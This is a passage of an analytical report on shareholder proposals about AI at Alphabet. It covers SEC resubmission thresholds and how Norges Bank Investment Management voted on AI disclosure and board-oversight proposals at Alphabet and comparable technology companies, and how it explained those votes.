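| Board oversight of AI | 2 | 3.74% (2026) | 15% | Yes | 6% |
| Discrimination in generative AI | 1 | 0.46% (2025) | 5% | Yes | 3% |
| Algorithm disclosure | 1 | 17.02% (2023) | None, as the vote is too old | No | None |

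The threshold alone could explain why the targeted advertising proposal was not on the ballot in 2026. After three votes the proposal needed 25% support, and it had never reached 19%. Alphabet can keep the subject off the ballot until 2029, when the last vote will be too old to count. But the rule may not be why SHARE dropped the proposal. Each filer may submit only one proposal a year, and SHARE filed the one on board oversight in 2026, so it may have preferred the new subject.

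The data proposal is the clearest case for exclusion in 2027, because NLPC could hardly argue that two identical requests concerned different subjects. A climate proposal that won about 8% in 2025 and 7% in 2026 would also fall short of 15%, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says both proposals could return.

The misinformation proposal is more open to argument. The rule applies to proposals that address "substantially the same subject matter", and both Vancity's and Arjuna's were about Alphabet's role in spreading AI-generated falsehoods. Vancity could argue that its request for an outside assessment differed from Arjuna's request for a report. If that argument succeeded, the 2026 vote would count as the first on its subject, and 9.30% would clear the 5% threshold. The same argument would not help the board oversight proposal, because its 3.74% is below the threshold even for a first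 vote.

The SEC raised the thresholds from 3%, 6% and 10% with effect from January 2021. Under the old thresholds, proposals on targeted advertising, misinformation and AI training data could have returned at Alphabet in 2027. Before the SEC adopted the change, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, warned that the change would block many repeat proposals, according to IR Impact's *Rule 14a-8 reforms would halt many resubmissions, CII argues* (2020).

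## How did Norges Bank vote, and what reasons did it give?

Of the three AI proposals on Alphabet's 2024 ballot, NBIM supported those on misinformation and targeted advertising and opposed the one on board oversight. For the 2026 meeting, it again supported a misinformation proposal and opposed an oversight proposal. It also opposed the proposal on training data. Its votes on the five AI proposals from 2023 and 2025 remain unconfirmed.

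NBIM explains these votes mostly with standard paragraphs that it also uses for unrelated subjects at other companies. A reader can usually tell which part of NBIM's policy decided the vote, but not what NBIM thought of Alphabet's record.

### A big investor with few votes

The Government Pension Fund Global is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, and Alphabet is one of its biggest investments. In late 2025, NBIM held 57.7 million of Alphabet's non-voting Class C shares, worth about $18.09 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Norges Bank Takes $18.09 Billion Position in Alphabet Inc. $GOOG*. NBIM votes at Alphabet's meetings, so it must also own Class A shares, but the size of that holding is unclear.

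A rough estimate is possible by assuming that NBIM owned the same fraction of each class. Using the share counts from April 2026:

- Fraction of Class C: 57.7 million ÷ 5,456 million = 1.06%
- Class A shares at the same fraction: 1.06% × 5,824 million = 62 million
- All votes: 5,824 million + (836 million × 10) = 14,184 million
- NBIM's share of all votes: 62 million ÷ 14,184 million = 0.4%

Page and Brin had more than half of the votes. Even without the Class B votes, NBIM would have had only about 1.5% of the remainder at 2026 turnout. The figure could be much higher or lower, because an investor can favor one share class over the other. NBIM also warns that lending out shares can make the number of votes it casts differ significantly from its holding.

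NBIM's announcements may matter more than its votes. In 2026 it said it would support a proposal for a report on customer data privacy risks, part of a campaign over Google's AI contracts with governments. The campaign then gained momentum, according to Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). More than 40 investors led by Zevin Asset Management already supported the proposal, but they held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet stock between them, roughly an eighth of the value of NBIM's Class C shares alone. NBIM says it does not intend its announcements to influence other shareholders, but they can, because they come out while others are deciding.

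### How NBIM decides and explains its votes

NBIM announced in December 2020 that it would publish its voting intentions. It wanted to be more transparent, according to Hinks (2020), in *NBIM set to publish voting intentions five days before company AGMs*. The policy took effect in 2021. NBIM gives a brief reason whenever it votes against a board's recommendation. In *Our voting*, its review of the first half of 2025, NBIM says it publishes its intentions in advance "where practicable".

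Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* (2024) explains that the fund generally supports boards because it helps elect them and trusts them to run the company. In the first half of 2024, the fund voted against the board on 5% of all proposals. It considers shareholder proposals one by one, and in the same period it supported 31% of those on sustainability, a category that includes social issues such as misinformation.

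NBIM refers to three tests in its reasons for rejecting these proposals. A proposal must address a material risk, meaning one important enough to matter to the company or its sector. There must also be "significant gaps" in how the company manages or reports that risk, though NBIM may consider whether and how quickly the company is improving. Finally, the request must not be "overly prescriptive" about the company's strategy or operations, or set unrealistic deadlines, targets or methods.

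NBIM's votes on Alphabet's 2026 ballot show how it applies these tests. It voted against a viewpoint diversity proposal because the proposal did not address a material risk, and against the training data proposal because it saw no significant gaps. When NBIM supports a proposal, its standard explanation is that it may back a request for "reasonable disclosure" if a company's reporting does not meet its needs as a financial investor.

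NBIM has become somewhat more open about why it votes with the board. *Alphabet Inc* (2020) gives no reason for NBIM's vote against a human rights oversight committee at Alphabet that year. NBIM also gave no reasons for voting against shareholder proposals at Microsoft's 2023 meeting, but it was explaining such votes by the company's 2024 meeting.

It also began publishing longer explanations for selected votes in 2024. NBIM gave specific reasons for a vote at Shell. Follow This' *Largest sovereign wealth fund, Norges Bank, will vote against Paris-alignment at Shell* quotes NBIM's view that Shell's energy strategy had changed under a new chief executive but kept the core of a plan aligned with the Paris climate agreement. NBIM's reasons for its 2026 votes on AI at Alphabet contain no comparable detail about the company.

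### The votes at Alphabet

| Meeting | Proposal | NBIM's vote | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Targeted advertising | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2023 | Algorithm disclosure | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2024 | Board oversight of AI | Against | Probably too prescriptive |
| 2024 | Generative AI misinformation | For | Unconfirmed |
| 2024 | Targeted advertising | For | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | Discrimination in generative AI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
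| 2025 | Data for AI training | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | Targeted advertising | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2026 | Misinformation | For | Supports reasonable disclosure |
| 2026 | Customer data privacy | For | Supports reasonable disclosure |
| 2026 | Board oversight of AI | Against | No significant gaps |
| 2026 | Data for AI training | Against | No significant gaps |
| 2026 | Water use and AI | Against | No significant gaps |
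| 2026 | Emissions goals and AI energy demand | Against | No significant gaps |

The 2024 votes come from Stewart and Meng, and the 2026 entries are NBIM's published voting intentions. These are not a reliable guide to the 2023 and 2025 votes, because NBIM aims to be consistent but cautions that this does not mean voting the same way every year or at every company.

NBIM's reason for its 2024 oversight vote is uncertain because Stewart and Meng's study appears to contain a mistake. The study lists NBIM's "overly prescriptive" paragraph as a reason for opposing the targeted advertising proposal, but its voting table shows that NBIM supported that proposal. The paragraph probably belongs to the oversight proposal. The study also lists Fidelity International, Legal & General and Schroders as opponents of the advertising proposal, but the table shows that all three supported it and opposed the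 oversight proposal. Two of their explanations discuss board oversight instead of advertising.

If that reading is right, NBIM thought asking the board to amend a committee's charter was too prescriptive. Aberdeen, which voted in favor, thought the request left Alphabet enough freedom to choose the wording.

In 2026 NBIM gave a different reason for voting against SHARE's oversight proposal, which was that there were no significant gaps. Alphabet had created its Risk and Compliance Committee by then, which might explain the change, but NBIM's paragraph does not mention the committee.

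NBIM was more willing to challenge the founders' control. It supported equal voting rights at Alphabet in 2020 and 2026, arguing that votes should be proportionate to economic ownership and that any unequal rights should be temporary. At Meta's 2026 meeting, it also supported a proposal to publish voting results by share class, which Alphabet does not do.

NBIM supported more reporting on misinformation, but this did not amount to a loss of confidence in Alphabet's directors. It voted for all ten of them in 2026, including Page and Brin. NBIM sometimes votes against directors when it thinks a board has handled social issues badly, as it did at nine companies in 2023, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Norges Bank Investment Management Reports on Stewardship* (2024).

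### The same subjects at other companies

NBIM's votes on similar proposals elsewhere follow a clear pattern.

| Subject | NBIM voted for | NBIM voted against |
|---|---|---|
| AI misinformation | Microsoft 2023 and 2024, Meta 2024, Alphabet 2024 and 2026 | None |
| AI-driven targeted advertising | Alphabet 2024, Meta 2024 | None |
| General reporting on AI use | Apple 2024, Netflix 2024, Warner Bros. Discovery 2024 | None |
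| Board oversight of AI | None | Amazon 2024, Alphabet 2024 and 2026 |
| Data for AI training | None | Microsoft 2024, Apple 2025, Alphabet 2026, Meta 2026 |

The table combines voting records from Stewart and Meng with NBIM's lists for the 2026 meetings. NBIM's lists also confirm its votes at Microsoft's December 2023 and December 2024 meetings.

On these subjects, NBIM generally favored more disclosure but opposed changes to how boards oversee AI. That fits its habit of letting a company's directors run it. The votes on training data are harder to explain, because those proposals also asked for disclosure.

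The closest comparison is Microsoft's 2024 meeting, where shareholders proposed two annual reports, one on the risks of AI misinformation and one on the risks of using improper data to train AI. Each report would have described Microsoft's steps against the risk and how well they worked. NBIM voted for the misinformation report and against the data report, saying it saw no significant gaps on data. Since the requests had almost the same form, NBIM probably voted differently because of how it viewed the subjects or Microsoft's existing reporting on them.

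Aberdeen and Legal & General voted the opposite way on both proposals. Aberdeen thought Microsoft already reported thoroughly on its efforts against misinformation, and cited a new report on responsible AI. On training data, it found a pledge to prevent copyright infringement but no detailed strategy. NBIM may have had a good answer to this, but its paragraph does not name the Microsoft policies or reports that NBIM considered adequate.

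In 2026, NBIM supported the report on customer data privacy at Alphabet but not the one on training data. At Meta it supported an assessment of how generative AI chatbots affect data protection, and again opposed a report on training data. It may see more need for disclosure about what happens to users' information than about where companies get data to train their models. But the two concerns overlap, because companies can train models on what users type.

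### How much can a standard paragraph reveal?

NBIM's standard reasons are of some use to filers. When NBIM cites a lack of significant gaps in a company's reporting, the filer learns that the problem was not an immaterial subject or an overly detailed request. The filer could return with better evidence that the reporting is inadequate. But NBIM does not say which evidence it used, so the filer can't tell how close the proposal came to winning its support.

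NBIM's stated reason for voting in favor is even less informative. At Microsoft in 2023, it used identical wording to support proposals on tax transparency, operations in countries with human rights problems, and AI misinformation. It used the same paragraph to support a misinformation proposal at Alphabet in 2026, although the filer wanted a third-party assessment and not just a company report. NBIM did not explain why it found the outside assessment acceptable.

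NBIM may have analysed the proposals carefully even though it gave its reasons in standard wording. Its portfolio managers took part in voting decisions at 567 companies in the first half of 2024, and NBIM tries to hold regular discussions with the companies in which it has its largest holdings. Those discussions could have influenced its votes on Alphabet without appearing in its published reasons.

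Even so, the uniform results suggest that the subject mattered more than the company. NBIM said it found no significant gaps on training data at four large technology companies, and it wanted more disclosure about misinformation from all three companies where it voted on that subject. The companies may be alike in these respects, or NBIM may have a general view on each subject and seldom find a reason to depart from it.

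NBIM's votes on human rights due diligence, the process by which a company checks whether it is harming people's rights, were less uniform. NBIM opposed a proposal for it at Microsoft in 2025, as Skjeseth (2025) reported in *Norway*, but supported one at Meta in 2026. The Microsoft proposal followed reports that the Israeli military had used the company's products for mass surveillance of Palestinians. NBIM might have seen a gap at Meta that it did not see at Microsoft, or preferred one request to the other. Its standard paragraph on the Meta vote does not show which explanation is right.

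NBIM's 2023 annual report on responsible investment also recaps its views on responsible AI, according to the Society for Corporate Governance. But NBIM referred only to its general voting guidelines when giving reasons for its 2026 votes at Alphabet, so those reasons do not show how its views on AI affected its decisions.

### Falling support for sustainability proposals

NBIM backed nine (60%) of the 15 AI proposals in Stewart and Meng's study. That rate was below the European average, but twice the American average and almost twice NBIM's support rate for sustainability proposals in early 2024.

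Its support for sustainability proposals appears to have fallen since then, from 34% in 2024 to 23% in 2025. The mix of proposals changes from year to year, so the fall does not necessarily mean that NBIM became stricter. For example, NBIM supported eight of the 11 AI proposals in the study that came to a vote by June 2024, but only one of the four that followed. Two of those four were about training data and one was about the use of AI in oil and gas production, subjects that none of the earlier 11 covered. The fourth was about misinformation, and NBIM supported it as before.
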